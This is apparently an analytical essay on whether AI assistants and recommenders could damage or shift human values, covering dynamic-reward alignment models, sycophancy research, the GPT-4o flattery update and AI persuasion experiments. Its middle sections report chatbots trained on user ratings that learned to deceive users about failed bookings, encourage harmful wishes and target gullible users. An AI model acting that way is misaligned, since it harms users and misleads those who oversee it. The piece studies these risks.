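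The chatbot in Teng's experiment does badly on the process test. Its purpose was hidden from participants, who had not agreed to let it adjust their moral judgements. Participants found it no more convincing than the neutral chatbot, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, since people can notice such an attempt and still find it unconvincing. The chatbot may also have offered good arguments, so it is unclear whether it bypassed anyone's reason. It made people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, and whether either change was a harm or an improvement depends on what one thinks of the acts.

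Abolition doesn't fully pass the process test either. The *Brookes* diagram persuaded people partly by horrifying them, boycotts put pressure on neighbours, and the Union army left slaveholders no choice. The test can give an assessor grounds for suspicion, but people can reach bad values through honest discussion and can be tricked into good ones.

### Whether people endorse the change

One way to tell the difference is to ask the people concerned. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and that a platform could ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, applies a similar idea. Its rubric counts a change of moral position as genuine learning if the user has thought about the AI's view, integrated it carefully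 and feels that it represents their own values.

Asking people works well when they have regrets, but badly when the influence has altered the standard by which they judge. The philosopher Jon Elster described one way this happens in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, a want that shrinks to fit what is available without the person deciding that it should. Someone whose want has shrunk in this way will say they don't mind going without. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with deliberate self-discipline, such as a Stoic's training to want less, and with learning, such as tasting the grapes and finding them sour.

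Thinking harder may not help people check their own values. Imagine a woman who learned as a child that women should not handle money. She asks herself whether she minds having no bank account, consults her values and finds that she doesn't. She may have reflected carefully and honestly, but her answer comes from the teaching she was trying to check. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, wrote that making a contented slave required making a thoughtless one. The woman's case is a harder problem for the endorsement test because she has not stopped thinking.

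Adapting is not always a loss. Few people would want a pianist who lost the use of a hand and came to love conducting to long for the piano again. Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, whereas a preference that comes from experience tends to stay. An assessor could therefore restore the option and see whether people still reject it.

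Nobody seems to have asked the participants in Teng's experiment whether they approved of their new ratings. The ratings lasted two weeks, but this would be equally true whether the participants had thought the matter over or had never noticed a change.

### A model with two selves

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, usually assumes that what people want stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

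M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R<sub>θ</sub>⟩

- **S** is the set of possible states of the world.
- **Θ** is the set of a person's possible cognitive states. Each state, θ, includes whatever affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- **A** is the set of actions open to the AI.
- **T** gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the AI's action.
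- **R<sub>θ</sub>** is the reward function, which gives the value that a person in state θ would place on each step.

The AI's action can therefore change both the world and how the person scores it. A person in one cognitive state can also score steps that happen while they are in another, just as a sober person can have views about what friends should let them do when drunk. The model does not separate values from moods or mistaken beliefs, so a change in cognitive state, θ, is not necessarily a change in values.

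In the paper's main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to a step if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 if it does nothing and 100 if it shows them. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and there are three steps.

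| Who scores the steps | The AI never shows the theories | The AI always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob scores all three | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Influenced Bob scores all three | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob scores each step as he is when it begins | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The earlier and later Bobs rank the outcomes in opposite orders, and no policy is best for both. Letting Bob score each step by his values at the time makes converting him worthwhile after one bad step, though this scoring may look like a fair compromise. Over two steps, conversion would not be worthwhile, because it would total 0, compared with 20 without it.

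Objecting more strongly, say with −1,000, would not necessarily protect natural Bob. Influenced Bob could raise his numbers too, and the model has no rule for converting one Bob's points into the other's.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding what the AI should do.

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Show the theories | Makes it worth changing people so that they are easier to please |
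| Final reward | The person at the end | Show the theories | Ignores all earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing if he starts natural, show them if he starts influenced | Can lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on improving on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | Do nothing | May permit little beyond inaction |
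| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing while he is natural, show them once he is influenced | Still allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Depends on the state chosen | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

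Another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, shows how siding with the earlier self can go wrong, though it may look like the cautious choice. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) is the paper's own attempt at a safe standard. It chooses among the policies that no possible self would rank below inaction. In Bob's case, even one showing would leave natural Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so inaction is the only policy left.

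That seems right for Bob, but the same numbers also fit Diana. She is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and wants the nudges even when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that nobody should convert Bob. Yet any formula that uses only these numbers must give the same answer for both. This is one of the main reasons Carroll and colleagues doubt that a fully satisfactory standard exists.

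One reply is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the cases. Diana may have hired the trainer, for instance, while Bob never asked for anything. The process test relies on such facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate simple cases, but they doubt that anyone could capture everything relevant in a setting as open-ended as social media. They conclude that designers must choose between extreme caution and contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another without a theory of acceptable influence.

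Kanwal and Tran reply that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial because it would usually recommend inaction, whereas influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would let an AI pursue a person's well-being, with limits on how much conflict it may create between the four layers of preference and how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back. But the person looks back after being influenced, and Bob is delighted after three steps, so his case passes the limit on dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also want beliefs to be well grounded and influence not to be manipulative, and those requirements would have to rule out his case.

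### Whether any test can be neutral

A sceptic can argue that anyone who judges whether values have been damaged already has values of their own. A slaveholder of 1750 would have seen his great-grandchildren's views on slavery as corruption. If the later generation judges instead, it will approve of whatever influence succeeded in shaping its values. Some philosophers therefore appeal to an ideal observer who is informed, impartial and calm. Roderick Firth required this observer to be omniscient, so nobody can consult one, and deciding what makes an observer ideal is partly a moral choice.

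An assessor also cannot simply look for values with a respectable origin. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to cast doubt on them. If an unchosen origin discredited a value, it would discredit almost all values, probably including those people use to criticise AI systems. The sceptic concludes that "damage" just means moral change that the speaker dislikes.

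The sceptic seems right that no test is free of values, but some tests need much less agreement than others. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can change what people intend, so doing what they intend is not enough to keep them safe. They want AI systems to preserve people's long-term agency as a separate goal. Nora Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

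The revision test is whether people can still meet rival views, weigh them, change their minds and act on the result without unbearable consequences. People with opposed values can all want mistakes to stay correctable. Even someone sure they are right has a reason to want this, because the other side might win.

The test is useful in the case of slavery. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider antislavery petitions. An observer could recognise both as obstacles to revision without first deciding that slavery was wrong. Today's conviction that slavery was wrong is very firm but still open to revision, since anyone can read the old proslavery pamphlets, even though almost nobody is persuaded by them.

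Bob is a harder case. His change is reversible, because he returns to his natural state as soon as the AI stops, but while he is influenced he will never ask it to stop. If the AI's makers had learned his preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist, the AI would pull him back whenever he drifted away from those beliefs. Asking him again later might not help, because he could repeat the same preferences. An assessor therefore has to establish both that a change could be undone and that someone has the means and a reason to undo it.

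The revision test has drawbacks. A campaign that made a whole generation crueller would pass if it left them free to reconsider, while the test would rule out making the rejection of slavery irreversible. Being easily swayed is also different from being able to revise one's judgements. The participants in Teng's experiment moved in whichever direction the chatbot pushed, which shows that their judgements were not fixed, but not that they could have corrected them for good reasons.

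The first drawback matters less than it seems when assessing existential risk, because a generation that can reconsider its values may recover. It makes sense to use the revision test to decide whether a change is the kind of damage that could lead to moral extinction, and the process test to find changes worth examining. People's endorsement of a change deserves less weight, especially when the influence has affected the values they use to reflect on it.

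### The tests applied to the assistant

Suppose 60% of the assistant's users think adult children have a duty to care for ageing parents, and ten years later 30% do. Among similar people who don't use the assistant, the share falls only to 50%. Most users say they are comfortable with their new view.

On the process test, nobody at the company intended the change and few users noticed it. There was an incentive for it, because tired carers tend to give high ratings to an assistant that tells them they have done enough. Users had agreed to receive advice, but hardly to having their values changed. To judge whether the assistant bypassed their reason, an assessor would have to read a sample of the conversations. The change looks like moral learning if the assistant set out the strain on carers, the quality of care homes and what the parents wanted. If the assistant mostly flattered people,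 the change looks like manipulation, even if the new view is sensible.

The assessor can learn little from the users' comfort, since people who no longer believe in the duty will not feel that they have neglected it. Elster's ladder would be a more informative test. The assessor could find places where affordable home help had become available and see whether the sense of duty returned. If it did, many users had probably given up the duty because they could not fulfil it. The assessor could also ask volunteers to stop using the assistant for a few months and discuss the question with other people, though volunteers may be unusually independent.

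The revision test depends on what happens when a user has doubts. If the assistant presents the case for the duty fairly, and users can follow the argument and sometimes change their minds, this is ordinary moral change, even if many parents have good reason to regret it. If the assistant reassures users until each doubt passes, and they have lost the habit of working through such questions with anyone else, the damage extends well beyond their views about parents, because they would be just as unable to reconsider any other value the assistant reinforced. An opinion survey would not detect this difference, because it could produce the same 30% whether people had thought the matter through or had lost the ability to do so.

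## Finding what would drive the influence

The assistant weakened users' sense of duty to their parents because reassurance earned good ratings, although nobody at the company intended it. Mass influence can arise like this, as a side effect of training a system to score well. An owner, an advertiser or a government can also exert it deliberately. People's values may also go wrong without any such influence, because people meet situations their moral judgement has never dealt with. An assessor has to look for different evidence in each case.

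### How changing people can pay better than serving them

Suppose the company counts how many of every 100 answers a typical user approves of each month. Frank answers get 70 approvals. Reassuring answers get only 60 at first, because the user finds them a little hollow, but they get 85 after three months, when the user has come to expect reassurance.

| Period | Frank answers | Reassuring answers |
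|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 60 |
| 5 months | 350 | 350 |
| 12 months | 840 | 945 |
| 12 months, judged by the user's original standards | 840 | 720 |

Over one month, frank answers earn more approvals than reassuring ones. After five months, reassuring answers overtake them, although the user would originally have approved fewer of those answers. This can happen without the assistant planning it. If training strengthens whatever earned more approvals over the year, it will strengthen reassurance.

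Training would have to connect an answer with approvals many months later, which is technically hard. A system that learns only from the immediate reaction to each answer might never find the strategy. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this protection can fail. They call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve a system's score but the system learns as if it would not.

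They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so a program that learns only from the present round should never cooperate. Simple learners behaved as expected. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still learned only from the present round. Q-learning, a standard training method, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs without such selection.

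Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which article each user will click. The simulation was designed so that users became more interested in whatever topic the service put at the top, and those who disliked the top article returned less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a system may look harmless only because its predictions are still poor. Moving learners between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused, worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

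Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a product and keep the one with the best figures. An assessor therefore needs to know how a company chooses between versions and over what period it compares them, as well as what it rewards during training.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated how recommenders shift users' preferences. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, and some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to engage. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over all the steps together. The researchers scored the results by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which stood in for having no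 recommender.

| Whose tastes score the content | Short-sighted recommender | Long-sighted recommender | Long-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning further ahead raised engagement by about a third, but the content was worthless by users' original tastes. The penalised version matched those tastes much better, as expected, since its training rewarded that. But it engaged users about 30% less than the unpenalised version, which gives a company a commercial reason not to adopt it. Even the short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, though less far.

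Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewarded shifting users' tastes, and they say that real users may behave differently. Both simulations show that the incentive can exist and that ordinary training can lead a system to act on it, but they don't show how often this happens on real platforms.

### Chatbots trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and prepared about 128,000 opening prompts covering 28 kinds of situation. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones, collected new conversations, and repeated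 this until ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, even with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky activity | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
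| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Many real users would reward honest advice, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users gullible. When 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice. A company that checked average behaviour would probably see nothing wrong. The trained chatbots also often scored about the same as before on public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

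Neither of two remedies fully worked. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but reduced the harm only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

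The researchers used simulated users and decided what those users would reward. Training over as many as ten exchanges produced little more harm than training over one or two, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They call what the chatbots did feedback gaming and distinguish it from feedback tampering, which would involve deeper and more lasting changes to users. The gullible users were gullible from the start, so the study is good evidence that approval ratings reward exploiting people's weaknesses, but only indirect evidence that they reward changing people's values.

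The targeting result bears on whether models should be personalised. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on average preferences serves hardly anyone well, especially people outside the English-speaking West, and that models should learn what each user wants. Gârbacea accepts that this could lock in people's values or make them easier to manipulate, but thinks universal safety limits would keep the risk manageable. However, training on averages offers one protection, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer and so can only exploit weaknesses that most annotators share. Personalisation removes that protection. Filtering had mixed results in Williams's experiment, which is a reason to doubt that general limits would fully replace it.

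### The flattering GPT-4o update

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

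The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests before the release looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April it had decided to change the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

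OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if users eventually saw through flattery, but long-term satisfaction also rises when people come to want what they are getting, as in the invented figures above. A safer measure would be one the assistant cannot improve by changing the user's standards, such as whether its advice turned out well. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests following users for longer and penalising models for signs of harm such as lost skills, because current training uses only people's immediate preferences.

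### How much approval training explains

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will tend to score agreement above correction.

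The simplest case shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose that a user holds a false belief and that the original model agrees with it in a share *p* of its answers. Let *d* be the extra reward for agreeing, and let β measure how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. After training, the share that agree is

p × e<sup>βd</sup> / (p × e<sup>βd</sup> + 1 − p).

If *p* is 50% and *d* is 0.2, agreement rises to 55% when β is 1 and to 88% when β is 10. If the original model agrees only 1% of the time, agreement rises to 7% even when β is 10, so a model that rarely gives in to users has some protection. In practice, rewards vary from answer to answer, and a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement in their experiments. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep sycophancy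 from rising above its original level.

A commercial chatbot team had the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides were exchanging thanks and good wishes, so a model that predicted thumbs-up ratings gave flattery higher scores. The team did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers. This probably reduces the pressure towards flattery without removing it, since Shapira's analysis shows that picking the highest-scoring of many candidates also amplifies any bias in the scores.

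Other evidence suggests that approval training is only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate examples of good answers. By the end of that stage, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A measure of how far models protect users' self-image, for example by accepting their version of events, rose from 41–53% in the original models to 74–84% after they had learned from examples.

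Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' preferences. The two papers are compatible, because Shapira describes when preference training increases sycophancy and does not claim that sycophancy starts there. Yang's models were also small and learned from fixed sets of comparisons, whereas the influence in the assistant example comes from repeatedly retraining a model on its own users' ratings. The evidence for that loop is still mainly Williams's simulation and the GPT-4o update, and user ratings were only one of several changes in that update.

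An assessor looking for this kind of driver should start with what the company measures. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a way to choose which versions of a chatbot to test by predicting whether users will come back within six hours, with the warning that this does not measure welfare, since a user may return because the first answer did not help. A company that used such a figure to decide which version to release would have a motive to lengthen conversations whether or not anyone benefited.

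The assessor should then look for effects on users. Kanwal and Tran propose a budget for influence, which limits how far a system may shift people's preferences, both in total and in any one step, compared with how those preferences would otherwise have developed. Even without a legal limit, an assessor could track both quantities by comparing users with similar people who don't use the assistant. A steady drift towards views that earn the assistant better ratings would be a warning sign, while an equal drift the other way would need some other explanation.

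### Influence that somebody directs

Somebody who wants to change people's views can also do so directly, by telling the system what to promote. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In the assistant example, a chain of care homes might pay the company to make the assistant speak well of residential care whenever a user mentioned an elderly parent.

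The Grok episode shows how easily one person can redirect a chatbot, but also how quickly people notice clumsy direction. A more careful owner would shift only the emphasis of relevant answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that AI would help attackers more than defenders here. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the intended view or behaviour, and an AI system can learn from the results. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, which is hard when people still dispute what counts as manipulation. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with others, but they would lose the conversations through which moral views improve.

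AI also removes the need for many people to cooperate in influencing a population. Twentieth-century regimes that tried to remake their citizens needed huge numbers of teachers, officials and informers. Whoever controls an AI assistant needs only the few people who can change its training or instructions. They could reward the assistant whenever users changed in the intended direction, and leave optimisation to find the methods that work.

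Most of those with a motive to influence people want something narrower than permanent control over values. An advertiser wants sales, and a party wants to win the next election. Rival advertisers and parties also push in different directions. A government that wants its doctrine to last for ever, or an owner with a fixed moral or religious mission, would have a stronger reason to seek that control.

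Someone who deliberately steers the assistant's answers may leave records. An assessor can ask who can change the assistant's hidden instructions, whether anyone outside the company sees those changes, and who pays for particular answers. Tests can help where records are missing. If the assistant gives balanced answers about home care in countries where the care-home chain does no business, but favours residential care where the chain operates, the chain's payments are a likely explanation.

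### Influence with nobody behind it

Dai's other argument is that human values could fail even without a faulty reward or a manipulator. Image-recognition systems often work well on pictures like those they learned from but fail badly on unfamiliar ones, and a change too small for a person to notice can make a system mistake a panda for a gibbon. Dai suspects that people, similarly, judge sensibly in situations that their upbringing and culture prepared them for, but that their judgements in other situations may be little better than random.

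Even an AI system that sincerely tried to help could take people outside that range. It might give them new powers faster than their moral ideas could develop, or offer pleasures that part of their minds could not resist. While searching for what people most want, it might find options that merely exploit a weakness in their judgement. Someone who asked it for the best moral arguments might receive one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. New technology has always created some of these problems, but Dai claims that AI will probably make them arrive faster than people learn to handle them.

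Suppose the assistant learns to imitate users' dead parents so well that millions of people talk to the copies every evening. The traditional duty to one's parents developed among people whose parents eventually died, so it doesn't make clear whether a daughter may switch off a copy that begs her not to, or whether she should spend her savings on keeping it running. She might act on whichever feeling was strongest that night. If millions of people did the same, new customs could form before anyone had properly considered them, much as culture might drift if AI gradually took over producing it.

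One objection is that people can reason as well as react. They have used explicit reasoning to cope with cities, contracts and nuclear weapons, none of which existed when human instincts evolved, and a person who notices that intuition and argument disagree can stop and think. Dai replies that intuition and argument often go wrong together, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want, and that cults and conspiracy theories show how badly reasoning can fail as a check. Dai's comparison with image recognition is only an analogy and doesn't estimate how often people's judgement would fail. But Dai does seem right that careful reasoning takes time, so the danger depends heavily on how fast new situations arrive.

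*How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a response to Dai, raises the sceptic's objection that a change may be corruption by one ethical system's standards and improvement by another's. The revision test partly answers this objection. The response also raises the more practical difficulty that once people and AI systems live closely together, it becomes increasingly hard to work out what values people would have had without AI. The comparison between users and non-users works only while there are enough similar people who don't use the assistant, and even they live among people who do.

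There would be no reward signal or secret instruction to find in such a case, so an assessor could instead look for moral questions that people answer quite differently when the wording changes slightly, habits that spread and that many people later regret, and new practices that become universal before courts, churches or parliaments have discussed them. Practices that changed much faster than people discussed them would deserve a closer look, though this would not prove that values were deteriorating.

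### Whether markets and complaints would correct it

Many people would expect these problems to correct themselves, because users who disliked an assistant's effect on them would complain or switch to a rival, journalists would investigate, and companies would respond to protect their reputations. The GPT-4o case partly supports this. OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release and withdrew the update soon afterwards. By 30 April, Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the episode. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems of this kind, even when users' ratings looked good.

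But the same market signal had helped cause the problem. OpenAI released the update because the people who tried it seemed to like it. The change was also sudden, so users could compare the new version with the previous week's. If the assistant had become slightly more flattering every month for three years, users would not have had such a clear comparison, and their standards might have shifted too.

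Users can put commercial pressure on a company to keep a model that its critics consider harmful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Yang and colleagues describe a backlash from users who had come to depend on it. The backlash does not show that dependence had damaged anyone's judgement, since people also protest when they lose ordinary products they like.

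Complaints also depend on people noticing that something is wrong. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) raises the possibility that every answer in a long series can be acceptable while the series as a whole narrows someone's outlook, so there may be no single answer to complain about. The paper doesn't claim to have measured this effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that sycophancy may hide a system's other faults. In the most worrying conversations, it may take an outsider to see the problem. *Position* (2026) describes users who developed delusions while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events. Relatives who later read the conversations saw how ordinary supportive language had become part of the user's evidence for that interpretation.

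*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed the flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks, and that many thought companies had made it flattering on purpose to keep people engaged. Withdrawing protects these users, but it can make the chatbot's ratings less informative. Suppose 20 of every 100 users dislike flattery and approve of 30% of the chatbot's answers, while the other 80 approve of 80%. The average approval is 70%. If the 20 critics leave, it rises to 80% even though no answer has improved, and the company may conclude that flattery works.

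Competition would help most if rivals attracted these critics by offering something better, and if other users could see the difference. It would help less if every company trained its assistant on the same kind of ratings, because they would all be competing to please users whose standards they were changing together. An assessor should therefore look at who is pressing for an assistant to be corrected. Complaints from regular users are useful, but outside testers, relatives and people who have stopped using it can notice changes that regular users have come to accept.

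## Measuring how far people's opinions can be moved

A company with strong reasons to change what people think may still fail to do so. The best evidence on whether it would succeed comes from experiments in which researchers expose randomly chosen participants to an influence, then ask all participants the same questions. The effect is the difference in average answers between those who were exposed and those who weren't.

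Researchers report effects in different units, which can make the same result look trivial or alarming. Some give the average movement along a scale, often from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Others use standard deviations, which compare the movement with how much people's answers normally vary. Still others give the change in the percentage of people who would vote yes.

### Changing what people see in a feed

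The first famous experiment on social media feeds tested whether they affect users' moods. For a week in January 2012, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. When they hid positive posts, users' own posts contained about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The effect was real, but far too small to notice in any one person. The study caused an outcry over consent when it appeared in 2014, and people still cite it as proof that platforms can control feelings.

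During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual one, where an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook alone. Those with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

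This seemed to show that the algorithm was not responsible, but it only tested what happens when people stop using one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. They were, for example, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt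 about the other party.

Removing an influence does not necessarily undo its effects, so finding no change after switching it off is weak evidence of what it did at the start. For example, if a regulator banned the flattering version of the assistant, users might keep the habits they had formed with it.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved hostile or antidemocratic political posts up or down their feeds and left other posts alone. Participants then rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer such posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with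 about three years of change in American partisan hostility, though that comparison mostly reflects how slowly the national average moves. The effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling and had gone by the final survey.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Conversations have produced much larger effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved participants 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed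 at the start.

In these experiments, telling the chatbots to supply facts and evidence made them more persuasive by much more than giving them personal information to tailor their arguments, which added less than half a point. The set-ups that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but they also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

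*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with an AI system or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000.

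| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI systems | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |

Much of the AI systems' advantage came from writing more and writing faster. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. AI also influenced donations in another experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence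 more.

Voters' opinions of candidates are harder to change than their opinions of policies. PsyPost reports an experiment in which a six-minute conversation moved American voters by nearly four points out of 100. That is still more than political advertising usually achieves. In experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

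Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the shift in their opinions after a month. In the 2026 policy experiments, the researchers asked participants again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on donations after four and a half months.

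### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

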